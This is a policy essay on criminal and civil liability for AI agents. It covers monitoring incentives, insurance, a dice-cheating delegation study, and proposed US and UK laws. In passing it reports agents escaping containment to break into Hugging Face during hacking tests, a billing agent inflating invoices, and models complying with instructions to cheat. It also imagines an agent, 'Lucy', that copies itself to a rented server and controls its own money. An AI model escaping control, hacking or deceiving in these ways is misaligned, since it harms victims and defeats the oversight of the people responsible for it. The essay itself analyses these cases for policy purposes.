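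In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees commit a wrong if the firm does not monitor them, and the government detects each wrong with a probability of one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If the firm monitors, only three employees commit the wrong, but the probability of detection rises to one in two. The firm then expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of monitoring, so it will choose not to monitor.

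The same thing can happen with an AI agent that might do $50 million of harm:

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that the firm has to pay for it | 20% | 80% |
| Expected harm | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected liability if the sanction is $50 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Expected liability if the sanction is $500 million | $10 million | $20 million |

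Monitoring halves the expected harm but doubles the expected liability. Raising the sanction tenfold does not help, because it multiplies expected liability by ten both with and without monitoring, so the extra liability from monitoring also grows tenfold.

This assumes that the government can obtain what the firm finds. Arlen and Kraakman think it often can, because prosecutors can subpoena a company's records and a company has no right against self-incrimination. Their example is Princeton Newport, a trading firm whose own documents and taped phone calls gave the government evidence against it. An AI agent's log would be at least as useful to a prosecutor as those tapes.

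An intent requirement can strengthen a firm's incentive not to know what its agent is doing. A manager who learns from the billing agent's log that its bills are false, and leaves it running, may be guilty of fraud. She can avoid this by switching the agent off, so an honest manager risks little by checking the log, except having to repay money for bills already sent. A firm that suspects its profits depend on the misconduct has more to gain from not knowing, and the doctrine of willful blindness covers only some of these firms.

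Arlen's argument also needs adjusting for software. Monitoring deters human employees because they fear losing their jobs or going to prison. An AI agent faces neither penalty, so monitoring it reduces harm mainly if the firm acts on what it finds. But a firm that finds a fault can correct every copy of the agent at once, which it cannot do with human employees. If monitoring cut the risk in the table from 10 percent to below 2.5 percent, it would lower the firm's expected liability as well as the harm, removing the perverse incentive.

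Fear of liability is likely to discourage only some kinds of safeguards. Arlen and Kraakman distinguish policing measures, such as recording and investigating, from preventive measures that make wrongdoing harder without making it easier to detect. A firm that must pay for its agent's violations still gains by restricting which systems the agent can reach. But it may keep poor logs, and then fail to notice when an agent gets past those restrictions.

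### Credit for monitoring and reporting

One solution is to excuse firms that monitor properly. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, the fine is twice the cost of good monitoring. A firm can expect to pay one fine if it does not monitor, but only the cost of monitoring if it does, so it will monitor.

But fully excusing a firm that monitors well creates other problems. A court has to decide what good monitoring is, and a firm that meets the standard pays nothing for the harm its business still causes, so it may do too much of that business. A duty to monitor also misses subtler causes of misconduct. Arlen and Kraakman point out that paying employees according to short-term profits can encourage them to break the law, and that courts find it hard to tell a bad pay scheme from a good one. Similarly, a hospital could check as many invoices as the rules required and still give its agent a reckless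 goal, such as "maximize receipts."

Arlen and Kraakman prefer a combined system. A firm that fails to monitor or report faces a very large penalty. A firm that does both pays less, but still enough to cover the expected harm. In the table's example, suppose monitoring costs $0.5 million:

1. A firm that monitors and reports would pay $62.5 million for a violation, which is the $50 million harm divided by the 80 percent chance of having to pay.
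2. Its expected liability would be 5% × 80% × $62.5 million, or $2.5 million, the same as the expected harm. Adding the cost of monitoring brings its total cost to $3 million.
3. A firm that does not monitor has to pay only 10% × 20%, or 2 percent, of the time. Its sanction would have to exceed $150 million to make its expected cost higher than $3 million.

The discount for monitoring therefore has to be more than half. Federal sentencing guidelines have given companies credit for compliance since 1991, though Arlen and Kraakman thought the guidelines created poor incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

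More recent policies are more generous to companies that report their own misconduct. Under a Justice Department policy revised in May 2025, such a company can avoid prosecution if it also cooperates and fixes the problem. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan later promised that companies that report financial crimes will face no prosecution, financial penalties or outside monitor, even if the press has already reported the misconduct. Haykel describes a similar approach to AI agents, in which developers would receive immunity from liability in return for independent audits and openness about their practices.

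Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer argue in *Profitable Misconduct* (2025) that reducing penalties for companies that report their own misconduct can increase the harm. A company run for its shareholders will report itself only if it gains by doing so, so the government has to offer a benefit. But a company that expects a lower penalty may commit more misconduct and confess later. In *The Perverse Effect of Corporate Leniency Programs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), they recommend mandatory monitoring, whistleblower programs and audited reports, which make detection more likely without making misconduct more attractive.

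This objection is strongest against complete forgiveness, which Arlen and Kraakman also reject because the firm would pay nothing for the remaining harm. Both arguments would count against forgiving a hospital that collected payment on false bills for a year and reported them when an audit was approaching. They do not rule out a discount for a firm that monitored its agent from the beginning, but the discount should depend on whether the monitoring works. NYU's *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) warns against exempting companies merely because they have adopted a compliance program that appears effective.

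### Firms that cannot pay

Liability will not deter a firm that has too little money to pay, even if it is held liable for every violation. Suppose a startup with $10 million in assets is considering the $1 million safeguard. The most it can lose is $10 million, so reducing the risk by eight percentage points saves it an expected $0.8 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so the startup will not buy it, just as the rich firm that pays in one case out of five will not.

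Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem among companies that sell AI legal services, many of them young and thinly funded. It cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that a party will ignore any possible liability above the value of its assets. Users can be judgment-proof too. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) give the extreme example of terrorists who use AI to build a weapon and don't worry about being sued. They also suggest that the failure of an AI system running critical infrastructure could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which few companies could pay.

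The best evidence that liability gaps affect safety comes from other industries. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws on research into environmental liability, including a 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower of a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post bonds against environmental damage. The rule made it harder for producers to escape the cost of damage through bankruptcy. Some small producers with poor environmental records left the business, and environmental outcomes improved. An earlier study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) found that growing liability for long-term hazards had led to more small companies in dangerous industries, apparently because larger firms wanted to protect their own assets from the risk.

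These results support the idea that firms respond to the liability they expect to pay. They also suggest that a large company could get around stricter rules for AI agents by having a small contractor with little money run its riskiest ones. The comparison with oil wells is limited, though, because well operators knew that wells could leak and roughly what cleanup would cost. Firms that deploy agents may not know what could go wrong, and they cannot respond sensibly to risks they have not thought of.

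### Replacing staff with agents

If the law punishes wrongdoing by employees but not by AI agents, firms have a reason to replace employees with agents. Suppose a hospital can do its billing with clerks for $1 million a year or with an agent for $1.1 million, and either option would cause $0.5 million of expected harm through false bills. Suppose also that the hospital has to pay for half of the harm if clerks cause it but only a tenth if the agent does.

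| | Clerks | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of doing the billing | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Expected harm to others | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Expected liability | $0.25 million | $0.05 million |
| Total cost to the hospital | $1.25 million | $1.15 million |
| Total cost to society | $1.5 million | $1.6 million |

The hospital will choose the agent, even though the clerks cost society less. In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis asserts that some corporations have already discovered this loophole and are rapidly automating parts of their business to limit their liability. Their motive is hard to verify because an agent is usually cheaper than the people it replaces, so a firm that automates its billing would probably have done so under any liability rule.

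The effect of liability gaps on which agent a firm chooses may be more important. Mukherjee and Chang warn that an AI system's autonomy shields its user, deployer and developer from liability by obscuring what they intended or could foresee. In Michael Coscia's spoofing case, the jury could look at the rules he had ordered for his trading program. A trader who wants the same profits with less legal risk might give a learning agent a general goal and let it find the method. If that agent is also harder to control, the law has encouraged the more dangerous design.

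### Cheating by setting a goal

Experiments suggest that people find it easier to cheat by delegating to AI, even without a legal advantage. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported, so participants could earn more by lying.

In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the die rolls themselves, while the other three had to delegate the reports to a simple program. People in the second group wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6." Those in the third chose whether to train the program on examples from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player. Those in the fourth set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize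 profit." A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Its results were very similar to those of the first.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the program | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort with lying. Someone who writes "report 6" has to admit to himself that he is lying, but turning a dial toward profit lets him get a false report without explicitly asking for one. In a supplementary experiment, people who could choose an agent by its past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

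For the 15 percent figure, the researchers counted participants in the fourth group as honest only if they chose the most accurate setting, so someone who moved the dial by a single notch counted as partly dishonest. But between a third and a half cheated as much as they could, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Changing the labels at the ends of the dial did not change the result.

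Later studies used ordinary written instructions, which are closer to how people use AI agents today. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. People did not ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans, except in a game about declaring income for tax, where they did so slightly more often. Machines and humans differed more in how often they complied. When told to cheat fully on the die rolls, GPT-4 complied 93 percent of the time and human agents 42 percent, although the researchers paid the humans to follow instructions. In the tax game, the figures were 61 percent and 26 percent.

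Those results came from models that are now obsolete, and some newer ones rarely lie even when told to, as the customer-service tests showed. The findings about people are likely to remain valid longer. They are worrying because the vaguest instructions produced the most cheating and would also give a prosecutor the least evidence. A rule to "report 6" would be strong evidence of intent to cheat, but turning a dial toward profit resembles the ordinary business instructions given to the hospital's billing agent.

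However, the experiments did not vary the punishment for cheating, because there was none, so they cannot show how managers respond to a liability gap. Participants could also earn at most 60 cents, while a finance director has a career to protect. Delegation can also have good effects. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperative behavior in a different kind of game, where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

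### Other reasons to be careful

A gap in criminal law need not lead to carelessness, because a conviction is only one of the consequences a firm may face. Suppose the firm considering the $1 million safeguard would also lose $5 million in business and repairs after any violation, whether or not it was legally liable. The safeguard lowers the risk of a violation by eight percentage points, so it saves $0.4 million in expected losses. Together with the $0.8 million it saves in expected liability, this makes the safeguard worth buying. Civil suits and regulators' fines can add to the expected savings in the same way.

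In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models these incentives mathematically. One developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Each firm bears the cost when the language model does something unsafe, such as giving bad legal advice about a canceled booking. The developer decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then decide how much safety training to add, and finally compete for customers.

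Safety training has diminishing returns in this model. The avoidable part of a firm's cost is b ÷ n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety data, b is how much errors cost the firm, and β is how quickly the AI learns. If β is 0.5, doubling the data cuts this cost by about 29 percent. A liability gap would make b smaller, so firms would buy less data. They would still buy some as long as accidents damaged their reputations.

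Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the travel agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits. The developer may spend too little because its fees capture only part of the benefit. Requiring a minimum level of safety raises spending, but a strict requirement also lowers profits and could drive the developer out of the market.

The model covers common, fairly minor errors and assumes that the firm using the agent suffers when something goes wrong. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that annoys customers, but less so for false billing, where the government loses money and the hospital gains it, or for spoofing, where the victims are other traders. Trout argues more generally that market forces do most to prevent accidents that harm a firm's own customers, and much less to prevent catastrophic harm to outsiders. Reputation is therefore the weakest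 substitute for liability in many of the cases where intent requirements create liability gaps.

### Insurance

Insurers can reward care by charging safer firms less. Weil and colleagues suggest basing AI insurance premiums on safety standards and certification, much as car insurers already offer discounts for safe driving. Compulsory insurance would also help when firms cannot pay. If the startup with $10 million in assets had to insure itself for $50 million and was liable for every violation, the safeguard would save its insurer an expected $4 million. The insurer could then offer a discount large enough to make the safeguard worthwhile.

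But insurance also makes a firm less careful, because somebody else will pay for its mistakes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard. An insurer can monitor its customers, make them pay part of each loss, refuse to cover unsafe ones or fund safety research. Trout thinks insurance could work well for catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, but only if governments required it and designed the requirement carefully.

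Insurance cannot replace missing liability, however, because an insurer that covers only what its customer legally owes will pay nothing when the customer owes nothing. If the firm has to pay in one case out of five, the $1 million safeguard saves the insurer $0.8 million, the same amount it would have saved the firm, so the insurer would not offer a discount large enough to cover the safeguard's cost. To avoid this, a policy would have to pay victims whether or not anyone was legally at fault.

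Liability can also discourage insurers from investigating accidents. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, because the findings of a detailed investigation could be used as evidence of negligence. There are signs of this in cyber insurance, probably the closest existing comparison. The incentive not to know that Arlen describes thus seems to persist after an accident, when firms would otherwise learn most from an investigation.

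### When liability goes too far

Stricter liability can also stop firms from using agents that do more good than harm. Suppose an agent would earn a hospital $1 million and benefit patients and other hospitals by $5 million, while causing $2 million of expected harm. Society would gain $4 million overall, but a hospital that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 million, so it would not use the agent.

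Herbosch worries about this because AI systems improve through use, and much of the later benefit goes to people other than the first customers. Holding early developers and users liable too readily could delay that progress. Darryl Slabe makes a similar point about criminal law in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). Slabe argues that transporting nuclear waste serves one narrow purpose, so society loses little by discouraging some of it, while AI has a far wider range of good uses. A rule that convicted careful and careless labs alike would deter some useful work.

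These are good arguments against liability without fault, especially in criminal law. They are much weaker against liability for carelessness, since the hospital could use its agent and avoid liability by checking the agent's work. They also don't justify a gap that depends on whether a person or a program sent the false invoice. If society wants to encourage useful agents, it can subsidize them directly without rewarding the firms whose agents do the most damage.

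### What changed after the intrusions of 2026

Anthropic, like OpenAI, changed its behavior after the Hugging Face intrusion. Slabe reports that the incident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, which is how it discovered its three intrusions. Instead of suing, Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage.

The companies were under several kinds of pressure at once, so their conduct does not show that companies become more careful without a threat of prosecution. State attorneys general were pressing OpenAI for records, and members of Congress were proposing new laws. The companies also had customers to reassure and engineers who presumably did not want to lose control of their agents again. Slabe considers "a voluntary blog post, a commercial partnership, and a self-audit" inadequate as a system of accountability.

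To isolate the effect of liability, researchers would need to compare similar firms that faced different rules, as Boomhower could when Texas introduced its bond requirement. But the main AI companies all faced the same federal hacking law when these incidents occurred. Their public statements would not show whether liability influenced them either, because a company has good reason to say it acted out of concern for safety, regardless of the legal advice it received.

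Anthropic looked for old intrusions in its review, although Arlen's model suggests that a company afraid of liability would avoid doing so. Anthropic may have cared more about safety or its reputation than about the legal risk, or the legal risk may have been small. The hacking statute requires intentional access, so a company could admit to an accidental intrusion without admitting to a crime. The liability gap may therefore have made it easier to be open about these incidents.

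## Proposals for changing the law

Since the intrusions of 2026, members of Congress have proposed several ways to close that gap. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has warned that existing law might leave nobody responsible for acts that would be crimes if a person committed them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that the gaps matter especially for the developers of AI models.

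No new statute could make the Hugging Face intrusion a crime, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. Sponsors of the federal bills will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Barring the excuse that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The statute is part of the Civil Code and applies to civil suits. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

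AB 316 removes a defense, but the plaintiff still has to prove every element of the claim. Suppose the hospital's billing agent also inflates its bills to a private insurer, which sues the hospital for fraud under California law. AB 316 bars the hospital from arguing that it isn't responsible because the agent acted by itself. The hospital can still deny that anyone there knew the bills were false, and the insurer has to prove knowledge as part of its case. AB 316 also wouldn't help the federal government recover its own money under the False Claims Act, because a state statute cannot change what a federal one requires.

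Utah adopted two related rules in 2024. Under the first, a business that breaks a law enforced by the state's Division of Consumer Protection cannot defend itself by pointing out that generative AI (software that produces text or other content) made the false statement or carried out the act. Under the second, which is in the criminal code, a person can be guilty of an offense if he commits it with the aid of generative AI or "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" the AI to commit it.

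The hospital's finance director did not intentionally prompt her agent to inflate billing codes. A prosecutor might argue that "otherwise causes" has no intent requirement, and that she caused the inflation by setting the agent to work. But "intentionally" more naturally applies to both verbs, and a court would probably want clearer evidence before concluding that Utah had abolished the intent requirement for every crime involving AI.

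Such rules may add little, since the tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected a similar excuse from Air Canada without a special statute. Their supporters can answer that the excuse will become more tempting as agents become less predictable. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes the observation that AI systems "may act in ways that humans would not have considered." Settling the point in advance also saves victims the cost of arguing about it. However, AB 316 still allows defendants to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and they can use the same observation to do so. The statute may therefore change how lawyers phrase the argument more often than it changes who wins.

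### New offenses for operators and developers

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would change what prosecutors have to prove. The senators announced it on October 1, 2026, a day after Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents. Graham described the bill as already introduced, but LaCasse wrote the next day in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the senators still planned to introduce it.

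The bill would amend the CFAA to set one test for an agent's operator and another for its developer. Published accounts of these tests differ.

| Account | Test for operators | Test for developers |
|---|---|---|
| 葉 | They knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking | They lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) | They deployed the agent recklessly | They designed the agent recklessly |

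The operator test in the first account is hard to apply because recklessness describes a person's attitude to a risk, and it is unclear what it would mean for software to be reckless. The second account makes more sense. The difference matters to developers because a developer that never thought about the danger could be guilty under the first account but not the second.

OpenAI both developed and operated the agents that entered Hugging Face. It could hardly deny knowing that they could hack, because it was testing how well they could do it. Neither account of the developer test would require anyone to have intended a break-in. If the first account is right, a similar case in future would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. If the second is right, prosecutors would have to show that staff consciously disregarded a substantial risk when they resumed testing.

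According to 葉, the bill would also let state attorneys general bring cases against operators and developers. This could matter as much as the new tests, because the federal government has shown little interest in prosecuting.

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested at the hearing that victims should be able to sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. This would help Hugging Face only if Congress also relaxed the CFAA's intent requirement, which applies to civil suits too.

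None of this affects the billing agent, because it did not hack anyone. The hospital could be convicted for carelessness only if Congress lowered the mental state required by the health care fraud statute or created a lesser offense, as Ayres and Balkin's principle would suggest. Congress would have to amend the spoofing ban separately.

The developer test also has a weakness. Asking whether the developer should have known that its model could find and exploit security flaws would exclude hardly anyone, because most advanced models can now do this. Liability would then depend almost entirely on the safeguards, which puts developers of open-weight models in a difficult position because anyone can download such a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models,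 arguing that they strengthen defenses and transparency.

The bill could amount to a ban on releasing capable open-weight models. Hawley's supporters could reply that a jury would ask only whether the safeguards were reasonable, and that a developer is not to blame for a stranger's determined effort to remove them. But if someone can remove them in an afternoon, a jury might well decide that they were never reasonable. Congress may want such a ban, but it should decide that openly rather than leave it to a jury in a hacking case.

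### Making the deployer answer for the agent's acts

Other proposals would attribute an AI system's conduct to a person. Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act in December 2023. The bill, which Ayres and Balkin cite as an example of strict liability, would have made a person who deployed an AI model liable for its violations of securities law unless that person had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

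If a firm's agent had manipulated a stock's price, the dispute under this bill would have been about the firm's precautions rather than its managers' intent. But a change to securities law would not have affected the ban on spoofing in futures markets, where Michael Coscia traded, because that ban is in a different statute.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, would apply no-fault liability to every law, criminal as well as civil. Whoever runs a model would be responsible for whatever it does. If Google ran Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on its own hardware, Google would be responsible. Axios raises the question of a business that builds an agent on an open model in somebody else's cloud. Under this rule, the business would pay if the agent harmed another company.

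This certainty is attractive, but the post relies on corporate criminal liability, which attributes intent to a company only if an employee had it. To make the hospital guilty of fraud, a statute would have to attribute both the agent's acts and knowledge to it, or stop requiring knowledge. If the statute attributed knowledge, a court would be convicting the hospital of lying even though nobody there had lied.

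Deployers would also object that they can't inspect the models they run, and a small clinic knows far less about its billing agent than the developer does. The clinic can choose a different agent or insist that the developer share the risk, but contracts often shift the risk to the customer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, complains that frontier developers use them to pass liability to customers who have little ability to test the models.

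Some proposals put responsibility on the developer. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and according to Stanciuc, a developer could be liable even if it had taken reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute has written a model state bill that would impose strict liability on developers, but only for catastrophic harm. At the Senate hearing, Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death.

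The last two ideas would not cover the false bills or the Hugging Face intrusion. They are meant for much worse events, for which the usual arguments for strict liability are strongest.

### Failing to prevent a crime

British law has offenses that fall between negligence and full responsibility for another's crime. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offense if someone associated with it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Parliament later created similar offenses for helping others to evade tax and, from September 2025, for fraud.

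The fraud offense applies to large organizations, those with at least two of the following: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million. A prosecutor must prove that an associated person, such as an employee, committed fraud intending to benefit the organization or its clients, but need not prove that any manager knew about it. The organization has a defense if it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures, or that it was reasonable to have none. It can face an unlimited fine, but this offense does not make its managers guilty.

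As written, this would not make the hospital guilty, because the offense still requires a person to have committed fraud and the billing agent is not a person. A version for AI agents would have to define the triggering event by what the agent did. It could borrow the parallel offense suggested in *Law-Following AI*, so that a prosecutor would have to prove only that a reasonable coder with the same files would have expected the government to overpay. The hospital would then have to prove that it had, for example, checked enough invoices.

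For hacking, liability could arise when an agent enters a computer without authorization. The law would have to drop Parliament's requirement of an intended benefit, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not obviously acting for OpenAI. The company would have to prove that its containment was reasonable, and its records of earlier escapes would be the main evidence against it.

US federal law has no general offense of this kind. American critics would probably object to making a defendant prove its innocence, especially while nobody agrees on what reasonable procedures for AI agents are. But the company has the records and chose the procedures, so it can explain them better than a prosecutor can. Limiting the penalty to a fine on the company also avoids the worst unfairness.

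Another worry is that companies will write policies without changing what they do, though British juries have not been easy to satisfy. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, of failing to prevent bribery. Skansen had reported the bribes itself and argued that a firm its size did not need elaborate procedures. By then the company had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment. A startup that deploys a dangerous agent could end up in the same position.

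### Duties that apply before any harm

A company can break a rule about testing or reporting even if its agent harms nobody. Such rules avoid much of the intent problem because they apply to decisions or omissions by the company's own staff, so a regulator does not have to work out what the agent was trying to do.

#### Agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and his coauthors propose that the law should require AI agents to be designed to obey it. They worry about "AI henchmen," agents loyal to their users and willing to commit crimes for them. The idea is still a scholarly proposal, but a legislature could require developers to show through testing before release that an agent refuses to falsify invoices or break into other people's computers, and could forbid hospitals from using agents that had not passed. A regulator might use tests similar to KnownLieBench,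 the customer-service test for lying, to measure compliance.

Knowing the rules is not enough to make an agent follow them, since agents knowingly joined an unethical attack on Hugging Face. A duty to build law-following agents would need an exception for tests like OpenAI's, in which the developer deliberately turns off safeguards. That exception would have to require containment, which failed in July.

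It makes sense to start with a few clear prohibitions, because lawyers might object that law in general is too uncertain for software to apply. Two appeals courts can disagree about what a statute means, and an agent that refused every doubtful request would be useless. But an agent can follow a rule against logging in with a stranger's password without having to interpret the CFAA.

#### Identifying agents

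Two bills would help websites and victims find out who is behind an agent. Sen. Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed the intrusion (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Warner's office (2026) describes a draft under which the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents, and agents would have to show websites that they had valid authorization. NIST, the federal standards agency, would identify technical standards for authenticating agents. A House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would also have NIST develop standards for identifying agents and the people behind them (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). The standards would be voluntary for most organizations.

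These rules suit disputes like *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where a company declined to have its assistant identify itself. They would have done little to help Hugging Face, since an agent using stolen credentials is unlikely to identify who sent it. Supporters can reply that once legitimate agents carry identification, websites can block those without it. But an agent that logs in as a human customer looks like a person, and websites might respond by demanding identification from people too.

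#### Reporting incidents

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require leading AI companies to report incidents and build the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* puts the maximum penalty at $20 million per violation.

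The White House has made a similar demand without a statute. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action," according to Stanciuc. The week before, leading AI executives had signed a safety commitment at the White House. President Trump called it "morally binding," but a court cannot fine a company for breaking a moral commitment.

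Reporting can also provide evidence of knowledge. If a company has to tell the government each time its agents escape, its managers can no longer claim that they did not know about earlier escapes. This would help a prosecutor prove recklessness and strengthen the argument that a company acts knowingly if it keeps testing in the same way.

A company required to report what it finds may look less carefully, so a reporting rule also needs a duty to keep and examine records. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, urged senators to require companies to preserve their agents' written reasoning and to admit independent evaluators during development. He warned that models might develop a language humans cannot understand within as little as 12 months, 葉 reports. If that happened, a company could keep every record and still be unable to tell a court what its agents had been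 planning.

### Proposals to limit liability

Some proposals would reduce liability instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI labs were seeking an exemption from liability, which he opposes because he thinks the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." Stanciuc reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law to new regulation.

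Bessent's remark does not establish what the labs requested. According to LaCasse, Hawley made a different complaint, accusing the labs of lobbying for an exemption from antitrust law. That exemption would let competitors make agreements, perhaps to slow development, but would not by itself stop a victim from suing. Tucker compares the coming dispute to the one over Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

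In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower proposal, the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, developers would have to publish technical information about their models, and they would lose the protection if they acted recklessly.

Supporters of such limits argue that fear of lawsuits slows useful products. At the September hearing, several Republican senators also stressed competition with China, though they were resisting regulation in general, not asking for immunity. A conditional exemption like Lummis's could be reasonable if the published information helped professionals avoid mistakes. A doctor, for example, can read about a model's weaknesses and decide not to use it. The exemption is much harder to justify when the victim is an outsider like Hugging Face, which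 never chose to deal with OpenAI's agents.

A general exemption would also undermine the position of the White House, which is relying on lawsuits to make AI companies careful. The hacking statute requires intent, so most of the claims that remain after an unplanned intrusion are for negligence or consumer protection violations. If Congress removed those claims too, a company could lose control of its agents without being liable to anyone.

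### The two cases under each proposal

The table assumes that each rule had been in force when the agents acted and that the facts were otherwise the same.

| Change in the law | Hospital billing agent | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Barring the excuse that the AI acted alone | Nobody new: prosecutors must still prove knowledge and intent to defraud | Nobody new: in a negligence suit, OpenAI could not blame its agents' autonomy |
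| AI Agent Accountability Act | Nobody, because it covers only hacking | OpenAI, on proof of recklessness or, in one account, inadequate safeguards |
| Negligence in place of intent | The hospital, and perhaps its managers, on proof that they carelessly failed to check the bills | OpenAI, on proof that it was careless to resume testing |
| Deemed responsibility for deployers | The hospital, on proof that its agent sent false bills, if the statute also attributes knowledge or stops requiring it | OpenAI, on proof that its agents broke in, with the same condition for intent |
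| Strict civil liability for developers | The developer, on proof that its agent caused the loss, if the law covers purely financial harm | OpenAI, on proof that its agents caused the harm |
| Failure to prevent, adapted to AI agents | The hospital, unless it proves that its procedures were reasonable | OpenAI, unless it proves that its containment was reasonable |
| Duties before any harm | The developer or hospital, on proof that it skipped a required test, record or report | OpenAI, on the same proof, even if no agent had escaped |
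| Broad civil exemption for AI developers | The hospital could still owe money if it was reckless, but the developer would owe nothing | Probably nobody |

The failure-to-prevent offense works best in these two cases. It would cover both companies without convicting the finance director, and a company that had taken proper care could escape conviction. But legislators would first have to define fraud by an agent when no person meant to deceive, a problem the British version leaves open.

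### Agents with no identifiable owner

Every rule in the table needs somebody to sue or prosecute. Lopez (2026), founder of the AI Rights Institute, points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez also imagines an agent called Lucy that has moved its money to a wallet only it controls and copied itself to a rented server. Nobody has yet documented such an agent, but Lopez sees no technical obstacle to one.

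Victims sometimes cannot find or reach an AI agent's owner. The Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service project in November 2026 to let people trace agents, much as the internet's domain name system helps them trace websites. The proposed AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name someone in the United States who can receive legal papers, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. A developer that failed to do so could not deploy its AI systems in the country.

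Courts can also act against an unidentified owner. In 2010, Microsoft sued 27 "John Does" over Waledac, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and obtained an order cutting off the web addresses that controlled it. A victim of an anonymous agent could similarly ask a court to have the agent's server disconnected, even with no prospect of damages.

If Lucy really has no owner, a victim could look for the person who let it escape. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that the owner of a tiger is responsible for not locking its cage. The comparison is useful because the law generally holds the keeper of a wild animal liable even after it escapes. A legislature could adopt the same rule for agents, so that losing control of one would not end a person's responsibility. But the victim would need to trace Lucy to its origin, which may be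 impossible after many copies and modifications.

The developer of the underlying model may be easier to identify than the deployer. If no deployer can be found, a strict rule like the one in the CLAIM Act might still let the victim sue the developer, while a rule that holds only deployers responsible would leave the victim with no one to sue. The strict rule would be harsh on a developer that had released an open-weight model years earlier and could not recall it.

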